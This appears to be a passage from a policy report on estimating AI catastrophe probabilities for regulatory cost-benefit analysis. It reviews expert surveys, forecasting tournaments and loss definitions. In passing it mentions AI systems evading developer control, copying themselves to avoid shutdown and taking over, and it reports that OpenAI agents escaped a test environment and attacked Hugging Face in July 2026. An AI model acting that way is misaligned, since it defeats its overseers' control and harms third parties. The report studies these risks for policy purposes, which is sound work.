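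An analyst can estimate the slope for earthquakes or floods from past events. Frontier AI has no such record, and forecasters' answers imply different slopes. Extinction would kill about ten times as many people as a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity, so the ratio between the tournament's probabilities for these two events implies a slope at the top of the curve. The AI experts' answers imply a slope of about 0.6 for 2100 but about 1.2 for 2030. A single smooth curve may also be the wrong shape. An AI system capable of killing a tenth of humanity might be capable of killing nearly everyone, whereas a cyberattack on the power grid might do enormous economic damage without causing anywhere near a million deaths. Separate curves for biological misuse, cyber misuse and loss of control would be easier to defend.

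### American or worldwide losses

The tournament, the Delphi study and FRI's biological study all count deaths regardless of nationality, but an RIA's main benefit figure covers only American losses. Americans are about 4% of the world's population, so 100,000 deaths worldwide from an evenly spread epidemic would include about 4,000 Americans. At $13 million per death, the loss in the main analysis would be $52 billion instead of $1.3 trillion.

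Multiplying every worldwide loss by 4% to estimate US losses would be a mistake. An attack on the US power grid would cause mostly American losses, while health authorities might contain an outbreak abroad before it reached the United States. It would be better to ask experts directly about US losses and collect worldwide estimates for the separate account of foreign effects.

State law offers little guidance on where victims must be for an event to count. The RAISE Act applies to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York, but its definition of catastrophic risk does not specify the victims' location.

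### When has AI caused the event?

Under the amended RAISE Act's definition, the model must "materially contribute" to the harm in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information publicly available elsewhere in a similar form.

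An agency that borrowed this wording would get a narrower baseline than it might expect. If a criminal group closely supervised a model while using it to shut down hospitals, the attack would probably not meet the cyber condition. The definition also covers only "foreseeable" risks. That limit makes sense for a duty on developers, but it would exclude an unforeseeable epidemic from the baseline even if it killed as many people as a foreseeable one.

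Liability law uses similar tests to decide who should pay. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026) excludes contributors too remote for any reasonable factfinder to consider a proximate cause. Abungu (2026) argues that courts should relax the foreseeability standard for some injuries by autonomous AI agents, because developers' own design choices can make their systems unpredictable. An agency can estimate a baseline without assigning blame, but it has to know how often the event would happen and how much of that frequency depends on frontier AI.

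*Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, comes closer because it counts only incidents that would not have happened without AI. This counterfactual test can give a very different answer from a count of incidents in which somebody used AI. Suppose a cyber catastrophe would happen in 1% of years without frontier AI and in 1.5% of years with it, and attackers would use a frontier model in four out of five cases. The probability of a catastrophe involving AI would be 1.2% a year, but AI would add only 0.5 percentage points to the probability of a catastrophe, because some of the attackers would have succeeded without it.

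The agency could use the full 1.5% in the benefit formula, since that is the hazard without the rule. But a rule that only made frontier models safer could remove at most a third of that hazard. If the agency assumed a larger reduction, it would be claiming credit for preventing attacks that do not depend on AI.

This approach also handles cases where AI worsens a familiar danger. Actuarial Review's *AI Generates Single Point of Failure Rethink* reports that analysts at the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter expect AI to make cyber events more frequent and severe, though they doubt that AI alone creates the single points of failure that usually concern catastrophe modellers. If AI increased the damage from a cyberattack from $60 billion to $120 billion, the attack would cross a $100 billion threshold because of AI, even though the attack would have happened anyway.

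Indirect effects are harder to classify. One estimate in rough notes from the forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) puts the probability of a very deadly conflict over the next ten years at about 25% without superintelligence and 60% with it, because of "destabilization". A war that broke out because governments feared a rival's AI would pass a counterfactual test, even though no model had helped an attacker or escaped control. The agency would do better to exclude such wars from the baseline unless its rule could plausibly affect them, and to state the exclusion.

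### Harms with no price

Permanent disempowerment presents a different problem because it may involve no deaths or property damage. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith notes that people who expected the AI systems in charge to create a good future could dispute whether disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. The Delphi study has a similar difficulty with "authoritarian lock-in", which it puts in the same category as 1 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues say lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to 1 million.

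An agency could assign these harms a dollar value, but no market or survey evidence supports one, and the choice would probably determine the result. Describing the harms separately is more honest. The agency should then avoid probabilities from questions that included those harms, or at least explain that the probabilities cover more than the losses it has priced.

An RIA should normally exclude falls in the value of equity from its total of harms, as the RAISE Act does. Otherwise, a one-week fall in technology shares could add more than $100 billion to the total even if the losses were only on paper, and if real damage caused the fall, the total would include that damage twice.

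### Overlap between misuse and loss of control

Misuse is harm that people cause by deliberately using an AI system, and loss of control is harm from a system acting against its operators' intentions. The Delphi study does not fully separate them. Its category for weapons and cyberattacks covers deliberate use, while "dangerous capabilities" covers harm from misuse, misalignment or accident. Harm from a biological weapon made with a model's help could fall into both categories.

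The panel gave these categories probabilities of 21.0% and 21.5% over five years. The combined probability is 21.5% if the categories cover entirely the same events and 42.5% if they never overlap. The study did not include a question about the joint probability, so an agency cannot tell where the experts' combined estimate falls between those figures.

To avoid double counting, analysts can classify an event as misuse if a person used the system intending to cause serious harm, and as loss of control otherwise. If a criminal told an AI agent to attack one company and it went on to disable a thousand others, the whole event would count as misuse. The misuse baseline would therefore include some failures of control.

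### A usable definition

An agency could count any incident, or series of incidents with one origin, that begins in a stated year, causes more than $100 billion in US losses within five years, and would not have caused losses that large without a frontier AI model. Losses would include deaths (valued at $13 million each), injuries, property damage and direct economic disruption, all in the dollars of a fixed year. About 7,700 American deaths would meet the threshold without any other losses.

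The $100 billion threshold matches the financial threshold in the Delphi study. In an epidemic that spread evenly around the world, it would correspond to about 190,000 deaths, fairly close to FRI's 100,000. The agency could therefore use some existing forecasts without extrapolating far along an assumed curve. In any new elicitation, it should also ask about losses above $1 trillion and $10 trillion, so that the curve's slope comes from the experts' answers.

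One drawback of this definition is that nobody appears to have published a forecast of exactly this event, so every existing estimate needs some adjustment. It also leaves out smaller incidents, whose combined losses could be large. The agency would have to estimate those losses separately, using incident records. Finally, the definition excludes disempowerment without deaths or measurable damage, which some researchers consider among the worst possible outcomes.

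The counterfactual condition is the hardest part to apply. After an epidemic, investigators might never learn whether the person responsible had used a model, let alone whether they would have failed without it. FRI avoided this problem in *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* by asking experts about the risk of any human-caused epidemic, and then how that risk would change if models reached certain capabilities. The median expert's annual estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% under several such conditions. An agency could ask its own questions the same way and treat the difference as AI's contribution, so forecasters would not have to decide what caused each hypothetical epidemic.

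## What do expert surveys say?

The two largest recent surveys of AI specialists are AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers and Saeri and colleagues' Delphi study of AI risk specialists. Both report probabilities of 10% or more, but for very different events. Probabilities that high would make almost any rule look worthwhile, so an agency that wants to cite them needs to know how the surveys produced them.

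### AI researchers' answers since 2016

AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports that the organisation's survey has run four times, most recently in December 2024. Each time, the organisers wrote to people who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading AI journals.

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports a 2016 survey answered by 352 researchers, about 21% of those contacted. One question was about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Respondents were told to assume that such machines would exist at some point. They then divided 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. The median answer for the worst outcome was 5%, which is a forecast conditional on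 such machines existing. The five medians add up to only 80%, so an agency could not use them together as a probability distribution.

The October 2023 wave drew 2,778 replies, a response rate of about 15%. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions as nearly identical to those in earlier waves, but the organisers widened the list of publication venues from two to six. Each participant got the question with five outcomes and one of three direct questions about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The median was 5% on three of these four questions and 10% on the other.

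AI Impacts published the December 2024 wave in September 2026. It had 1,580 respondents, about a tenth of the people contacted. The Czech technology site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that 1,489 respondents answered a question about extinction or disempowerment, with a median of 10% and a mean of 18%. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* also reports a median of 10% for an unnamed December 2024 survey, almost certainly the same one, with a quarter of respondents putting the risk at 1% or less and another quarter at 25% or more.

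The mean is higher than the median because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. A benefit calculated from the mean would be almost twice one calculated from the median, so an agency has to check which statistic it is copying. IFLScience, for example, reported the 2023 median of 5% as a mean.

### Wording and round numbers

The three direct questions in 2023 differed only slightly. One asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause extinction or disempowerment, and another added a deadline of 100 years. The third asked about the same outcome resulting from humans' inability to control advanced AI, and only this question had a median of 10%. Its median should not have been higher than the first question's, because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause that outcome. Naming a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

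The doubling of the median from 5% to 10% makes the effect look larger than it was. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few answers change. The share of respondents who gave a probability of at least 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on which direct question they got, and that difference of about ten percentage points was enough to double the median. The rise in the median between the 2023 and 2024 waves may mean that researchers became more worried, but a modest change in who replied could also have moved the median from one round number to the next.

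Wording had a much larger effect on forecasts of when machines would outperform people. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. These dates are 69 years apart, though they should be close together because occupations consist of tasks.

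AI Impacts' *FAQ* responds to criticism of the survey's extinction figures by pointing out that four different questions got similar answers, and that anyone who sees a 5% risk within 100 years must see at least a 5% risk over all time. This is good evidence that the typical respondent does not dismiss the danger, but much weaker evidence about the size of the risk. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, seems to agree. In the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, she describes the general belief in a "non-minuscule risk" as much more telling than the exact percentage.

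Critics cited in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* object that asking about extinction at all promotes the idea that AI is an existential threat. The agreement among answers to the four questions cannot settle this, because all four mention extinction. The organisers could test the objection by asking some respondents an open question about the worst outcome they consider likely.

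Another problem with using the extinction questions for a no-rule baseline is that they don't specify what respondents should assume about regulation. A reader commenting on Hanania's article suggests that some optimistic forecasters expect governments to restrict or ban the technology. Their answers would understate the risk without a rule, and the published figures don't show how many respondents reasoned this way.

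### The 2026 Delphi study

Saeri and colleagues did specify the policy conditions that participants should assume. Their 272 participants came from 37 countries and had at least two years in a relevant job or three substantive contributions to research on AI governance and risk. Of these, 214 completed all three rounds of the study, which ran between September and November 2025.

The study covered 24 categories of risk, from discrimination and loss of privacy to AI systems that pursue unintended goals. Participants rated only the categories in which they claimed expertise, so each category had between 34 and 163 raters. For each category, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was by September 2030.

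They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices but add no further measures aimed at AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to address AI risks. The table shows the average probability of catastrophic harm for four of the five categories with the highest expected severity.

| Category | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
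|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

Under business as usual, the average was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 categories. With mitigations, five categories stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

The first scenario is closer to a no-rule baseline than anything in the AI Impacts survey, though developers might add safeguards even without a rule. The second is too vague to represent any particular rule. The organisers kept the description short because they worried details would anchor the answers, and they acknowledge that participants may have imagined different policies.

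For dangerous capabilities, the study gives a 95% interval of 16.9% to 26.4% around the average of 21.5%. This interval describes how much the average might have changed with a different sample of similar experts, so it would be a mistake to use it in an RIA as the range of uncertainty about the risk. The experts disagreed with each other far more than the interval suggests. With between 34 and 163 raters, an interval of that width implies that individual answers had a standard deviation of roughly 14 to 31 percentage points. The interval also does not account for the possibility that the whole panel was wrong.

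Saeri and colleagues write that the values "summarize expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies". Forecasts are calibrated if events given a 20% probability happen about 20% of the time, and nobody has checked whether this panel's forecasts are. Saeri and colleagues also warn that small changes to the definitions of the severity levels could move some categories across the 10% line.

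The response format may also have raised the figures. Psychologists have found that people's probabilities drift toward an even split among the categories they are offered, a bias called partition dependence. An expert with no idea of the answer might have given each of the five levels an equal share, which would put 20% on catastrophe. The average severity for dangerous capabilities was 3.49 out of 5, and an even split would have produced 3, so the panel did not simply divide its points evenly. But an average probability of catastrophe so close to 20% should make an agency cautious. In its own elicitation, the agency could give half the experts a scale with more levels below "catastrophic" and check whether they put less probability on the top level.

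### Can all 24 probabilities be right?

The panel gave substantial probabilities to many separate catastrophes occurring within five years. Suppose the five categories with the highest expected severity have their published probabilities, the other 13 above the line have exactly 10% each, and the remaining six have 5% each. If the categories were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe by September 2030 would be about 93%.

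Saeri and colleagues warn against this conclusion because they expect catastrophic outcomes to be correlated. At the other extreme, if every catastrophe also counted as one caused by dangerous capabilities, the chance of at least one would be only 21.5%. Both cases fit the published figures, so those figures do not contradict one another.

A different calculation does not depend on the correlation. The expected number of categories that reach catastrophic harm is the sum of their probabilities, which under the same assumptions is about 2.5:

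expected number = 0.215 + 0.210 + 0.180 + 0.166 + 0.128 + (13 × 0.10) + (6 × 0.05) ≈ 2.5

If the chance of any catastrophe is only 21.5%, harm would have to be catastrophic in nearly 12 categories on average when one occurred (2.5 ÷ 0.215). If the chance is 50%, the average would be five.

A single event could count in several categories. For example, a biological attack that used a model released too early could count under weapons, dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics. Events that would typically be catastrophic in 12 categories at once are much harder to imagine, because the list includes environmental harm, unemployment and false information. The panel's answers therefore make most sense if the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years is well above 21.5%, perhaps around half.

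That may be less alarming than it sounds, because the study's threshold includes $100 billion in financial losses. If annual losses in a category rose from $10 billion to $20 billion, they would total $100 billion over the five years without any single disaster. Participants who added up losses this way could reasonably give high probabilities to several categories. But an agency could not use their answers to estimate the probability of the single-origin catastrophe defined in the previous section.

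It is also unlikely that any one participant believed all 24 figures, since different people rated different categories. One more question, about the chance of at least one catastrophe, would have resolved much of the uncertainty. Without it, journalists have supplied their own total. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that the experts assessed a 10% chance that AI systems could cause catastrophic harm, but the authors used 10% only as a level for comparing the categories.

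### Who replies

People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a survey about it. About nine in ten of the researchers contacted for the 2024 wave did not reply, so even a moderate difference in willingness would affect the results. Suppose half of the respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and researchers with this view were twice as likely to reply as others. Then only a third of all the researchers contacted would hold this view, and the median for the whole group would be below 10%. If the less worried researchers were instead twice as likely to reply, the share would be two thirds.

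In the 2023 wave, most groups responded at similar rates, which is some evidence against participation bias. But the organisers could compare only characteristics they could find out for people who never replied, and these did not include opinions about extinction.

Selection is a bigger concern in the Delphi study. The organisers invited 826 people by email or through other participants' nominations, and 163 of them (20%) completed the survey. The other 109 or so participants appear to have come through a public self-nomination form and professional networks, so there is no response rate for them. Participants then chose their own categories. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more concerned than other experts and may be especially concerned about their own specialities.

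The second effect probably varies by category. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth when all participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but twentieth among the specialists who rated the category's severity. The specialists do not seem to have been more worried than participants overall in this case, though the two questions measured somewhat different things.

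### Expertise in AI and expertise in forecasting

Knowing how to train a model does not necessarily help someone estimate the probability of an epidemic or a war. Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction* quotes the 2023 survey team as saying that AI experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth". The team describes the predictions as only part of the evidence. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than forecasters with good track records do. They chose specialists anyway because comparing 24 technical categories requires knowledge that most forecasters lack.

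Researchers' views seem unstable even on the technology itself. The date by which they gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The revision may have been sensible, since AI had improved quickly in the meantime, but it shows how soon the answers can become outdated. Respondents to the 2024 wave answered 21 months before publication. Both they and the Delphi panel answered before July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face.

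For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts about common arguments for and against worrying about AI safety. Field found that they fell into two broad groups, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent people might not be able to control. Most respondents (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate aims, such as avoiding being shut down. The least concerned respondents were also the least familiar with such concepts.

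Sceptics might worry more if they knew the arguments, or people who already find the arguments plausible may spend more time reading about them. A survey taken at one time cannot show which explanation is right, and 111 respondents is a small sample. An agency would therefore have little basis for discounting the sceptics' answers.

Field's result shows why the composition of a panel matters so much. Suppose everyone in the first group puts the risk at 1% and everyone in the second puts it at 25%, the lower and upper quartiles that Hanania reports. The mean would be 13% if the panel were split evenly between the groups and 5.8% if only a fifth of it came from the second group, though nobody on the panel would hold either estimate.

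### The case for a wide sample

Surveys can draw on larger groups than forecasting tournaments, which usually rely on people willing to spend many hours on the questions. AI Impacts invites researchers who have published at a defined list of venues, whether or not they have shown any interest in catastrophic risk. With 1,489 answers, the margin of sampling error on a share close to half is about 2.5 percentage points, compared with about 18 points for a random sample of 30 experts. An agency can therefore use a survey to answer the charge that only a small, unusual group takes the danger seriously. In 2023, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those respondents gave extremely bad outcomes a probability of at least 5%.

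A larger sample reduces random error but not a bias that respondents share. If most people overestimate the probability of vivid disasters, asking thousands of them will produce a precise overestimate. A larger sample also can't correct for a question about the wrong event. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* describes an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews, which is more recent than either of the large surveys. In that poll, 30.4% thought it very plausible that a self-improving AI system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years. "Very plausible" could mean a probability of 5% to one respondent and 60% to another, so analysts cannot use the result in a benefit calculation.

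Polling language models would add little independent evidence, though it would be an inexpensive way to collect more answers. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, put the AI Impacts extinction question to 241 models from 33 developers and compared their answers with those of 1,321 researchers. Kauk cautions that the models' answers are not independent judgments, because they probably reflect training data that includes published expert polls. An agency that treated the models as additional experts would partly be counting the same researchers again.

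## What do forecasting tournaments say, and how accurate are they?

Forecasting tournaments reward participants for being right, unlike surveys such as those by AI Impacts and by Saeri and colleagues. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, describe tournaments as competitions on equal terms that show which people, teams or algorithms give the more accurate probabilities. Participants usually have weeks or months to work on their answers, and in many tournaments the organizers also ask them to discuss the questions and write down their reasons.

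### How tournaments score a forecast

A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower Brier scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 10% scores 0.81 and one who gave it 30% scores 0.49. Forecasters can expect their best average score by reporting the probabilities they believe. This is also true of the logarithmic score, but its penalty for giving a tiny probability to an event that then happens is much larger, and it is infinite if the forecast was 0%.

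The Brier score is a poor measure of accuracy on rare events. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.1% and a forecaster says 1%. On average, the mistake adds 0.000081 to the forecaster's score. Saying 60% when the true probability is 50% adds 0.01, over 100 times as much. For an agency writing an RIA, the first mistake is far worse, because it multiplies the estimated benefit of the rule by ten.

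A related criticism is that focusing on short-range questions gives forecasters an incentive to be insensitive to tail risks, meaning rare and extreme events. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who did most to develop these tournaments, mentions this argument in the abstract for his SAGE Center talk, *Forty Years of Forecasting Tournaments*. He proposes a hybrid tournament that also covers long-range questions and rewards people for persuading others.

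### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

FRI ran such a hybrid from June to October 2022 and published the results in 2023. About half of the 169 participants were superforecasters, selected for their accuracy on short-term questions, and the other half were experts, mostly in fields such as AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons. They forecast first alone, then in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's arguments.

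Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 cannot be checked in time to pay the winners, so FRI used reciprocal scoring for questions about the years after 2030. Participants also predicted what other experts and superforecasters would say, and they earned more if their predictions were close. FRI also gave prizes for good written rationales.

Hadshar gives these median probabilities for the AI questions:

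| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| AI causes extinction or leaves fewer than 5,000 people | 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

AI experts and superforecasters disagree most about the near future. The experts' probability of a catastrophe is 35 times the superforecasters' for 2030, about seven times for 2050 and less than six times for 2100. This is awkward for an RIA, which would normally concentrate on the next ten or twenty years. The 2030 forecasts are also the most out of date, since participants stopped updating them on October 31, 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

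The experts' medians come from only about 30 people, who were not a random sample of their field. Across all subject areas, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated AI as a major danger. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* points out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually interested in debating existential risk.

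The format of the question may matter even more for probabilities this small. In a separate FRI survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when respondents gave a percentage and about 1 in 15 million when they gave odds. An FRI employee replying to comments on the announcement expected a weaker effect on tournament participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but even a much weaker effect could change an expert's answer by a factor of ten. An agency running its own elicitation could ask half its experts for percentages and half for odds.

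In their rationales, some teams argued for a low risk because they expected governments to regulate AI successfully, while others argued the opposite. Because some forecasts assumed successful regulation, the tournament's medians are probably too low for a no-rule baseline. The same problem was suspected in the AI Impacts survey but not confirmed.

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was unlikely but still worth trying to prevent. FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different threats to humanity, and both groups gave AI the largest share. This shows that people can put the chance of an AI catastrophe at about 2% over most of a century and still think society should spend more on preventing one, though it doesn't show that a particular rule is worth its cost.

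### Why so few people changed their minds

FRI paid participants to persuade one another over four months. According to Karger and colleagues, neither side materially changed the other's views.

This would be puzzling if the participants had simply been weighing evidence, since each side could see that informed people on the other side disagreed. Karger and colleagues suggest that people look for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. In support, they note that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. The same people overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

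Some participants blame the format instead. One wrote under FRI's announcement that such complicated subjects were too hard to discuss in comment threads, where a reply might take days. Another recalled waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the topic in the meantime.

Reciprocal scoring, which measures how well people predict others' answers, is weak evidence for choosing between the groups. The people who scored best gave lower estimates of risk. The five highest-scoring AI experts had a median of 3% for a catastrophe by 2100, compared with 12% for all 30. But five is a very small sample, and Hadshar reports that superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. Many superforecasters had spent years discussing forecasts together, so they may have known their colleagues' opinions without knowing more about AI.

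In spring 2023, FRI ran a more focused study with 22 people chosen because they disagreed. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) later presented the study in *Risk Analysis*. Hadshar reports that the "concerned" group, all domain experts, gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, while the "skeptical" group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%.

The two groups worked together to find cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change someone's forecast for 2100. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would find that an AI system could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or one percentage point out of 20. If they were right, the groups will still disagree almost as much in 2030 as they did in 2023, and an agency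 would gain little by waiting for them to agree.

The two groups were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, that within the next thousand years AI would have severe negative effects, such as a major fall in population or very low wellbeing. Much of their disagreement therefore seems to be about how soon the danger would arrive. Their similar long-run forecasts are of little use in an RIA, though, because at a 3% discount rate, $1 trillion in 200 years is worth less than $3 billion today.

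An agency should not use 0.12% and 20% as the ends of a range of expert opinion. FRI recruited people for the study because their views were far apart.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and domain experts had performed about equally well overall. Both groups had expected much slower AI progress than actually occurred.

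The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities that each group assigned to four outcomes that later occurred. Three were language models' scores on standard tests, and the fourth was a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025.

| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
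|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The participants were not pessimistic about technology in general. Both groups expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost much less by 2024 than it did, and they expected machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air to remove at least 30 times as much as the machines actually removed.

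It is tempting to conclude that the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk must also be wrong. The evidence for that is weaker than it looks. The four AI outcomes all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they amount to something closer to one surprise than four. They also concern what AI can do, and a catastrophe depends on a second factor:

chance of catastrophe = chance of dangerous capability × chance of catastrophe given that capability

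Someone can be too low on the first factor and too high on the second. None of the four questions tested the second.

A survey FRI conducted after the tournament helps show how much the first factor matters. Among the 78 superforecasters who replied, the median chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.225%. When FRI told them to assume that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, would exist by 2070, the median rose to 1%. They had put the chance of AGI by then at 13%. Under the same assumption, the AI experts' median rose from 2% to 6%.

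If the superforecasters had become certain of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their estimate would have more than quadrupled. It would still have been half the experts' unconditional estimate and a sixth of the experts' estimate conditional on AGI by 2070. Most of the disagreement was about what powerful AI would do once it existed. The calculation may understate the increase, though, because the question covered AGI in 2030 as well as in 2069, and the earlier date would leave less time to prepare.

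FRI also checked whether the people who did better on the 38 questions were more or less worried about the long run, and the correlations were all close to zero. An agency therefore can't yet choose between 2% and 12% by picking the group with the better record. Another batch of questions will resolve in 2030.

The check also gives reason for caution about the superforecasters' other successes. Individual participants failed to beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. FRI explains that many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. Forecasters who expect little change score well on such questions, and would continue to do so until the year a catastrophe happened.

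The median forecast of all participants was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, though it did not clearly beat the extended trend either. An agency therefore has good reason to use a panel instead of a single expert, and to show the panel the trend before asking for probabilities.

### More recent forecasts

The tournament was a single exercise, and AI has changed enormously since 2022. FRI now also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same AI experts and superforecasters new questions at regular intervals. Its early rounds dealt mainly with AI's capabilities, adoption and economic effects, so they do not provide a hazard rate. LEAP would be useful to an agency mainly because the panel already exists. Its members will build up forecasting records on AI questions specifically, and FRI could ask them about losses above $100 billion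 on the explicit assumption that no new federal rule takes effect.

Anyone can submit a probability to the forecasting website Metaculus and update it at any time. Hadshar's 2023 comparison gives Metaculus forecasts of 3.99% for an AI failure that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 and 1.9% for extinction. Both figures lie between those of the tournament's superforecasters and its AI experts. They are too old to use in a baseline written now, since Metaculus forecasters revise their views as AI changes. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) reports that in April 2026 the median Metaculus forecast for AI that can do all economically valuable work was 2032. An agency that uses Metaculus should record the figure, its date, the number of forecasters and the exact question.

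Metaculus users can update their forecasts constantly, but the scoring still gives them little incentive to be accurate about distant events or human extinction. Someone who forecasts an event in 2100 will probably die before the forecast is scored, and no one would survive to be rewarded for correctly predicting extinction.

Good forecasters also disagree. A reader commenting on *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* contrasts the superforecasters' 2.13% with the 25% given by 13 members of Samotsvety, a group with an excellent forecasting record. The 25% was their estimate of the chance that misaligned AI would take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill a tenth of humanity, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the different definitions are unlikely to account for a factor of twelve. It would therefore be misleading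 to cite "superforecasters" as though they had one opinion.

### The argument that the numbers are too unreliable

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, call FRI's tournament the most elaborate and well-executed exercise of its kind, but they think governments should not use its results. Their reason is partly political. They argue that a government must be able to justify restrictions to the people it restricts, and that it can't do so with a probability nobody can explain.

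Narayanan and Kapoor recognise three ways to support a probability. The first is induction from similar past events, as when an insurer predicts a driver's accidents from those of other drivers. This requires a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to the one being predicted. People have proposed animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes for AI, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that we can't infer from either whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

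The second is deduction from a tested theory. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact larger than any they have observed because they have recorded thousands of small ones and understand how frequency falls with size. AI risk depends on technical progress and on how governments and companies behave, and no comparable theory exists for either.

That leaves subjective judgment, which Narayanan and Kapoor describe as "feelings dressed up as numbers". They point to the spread of forecasts within the tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the probability of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less, while three quarters of the superforecasters put it at 1% or less.

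Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that a forecaster's track record cannot reveal a habit of overestimating rare events. In their thought experiment, two forecasters face different sets of events, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. The first always gives the true probability. The second does the same, except that they give 1% when the true probability is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that being 95% sure the first would get the better score would take on the order of a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score and a trillion with the Brier score.

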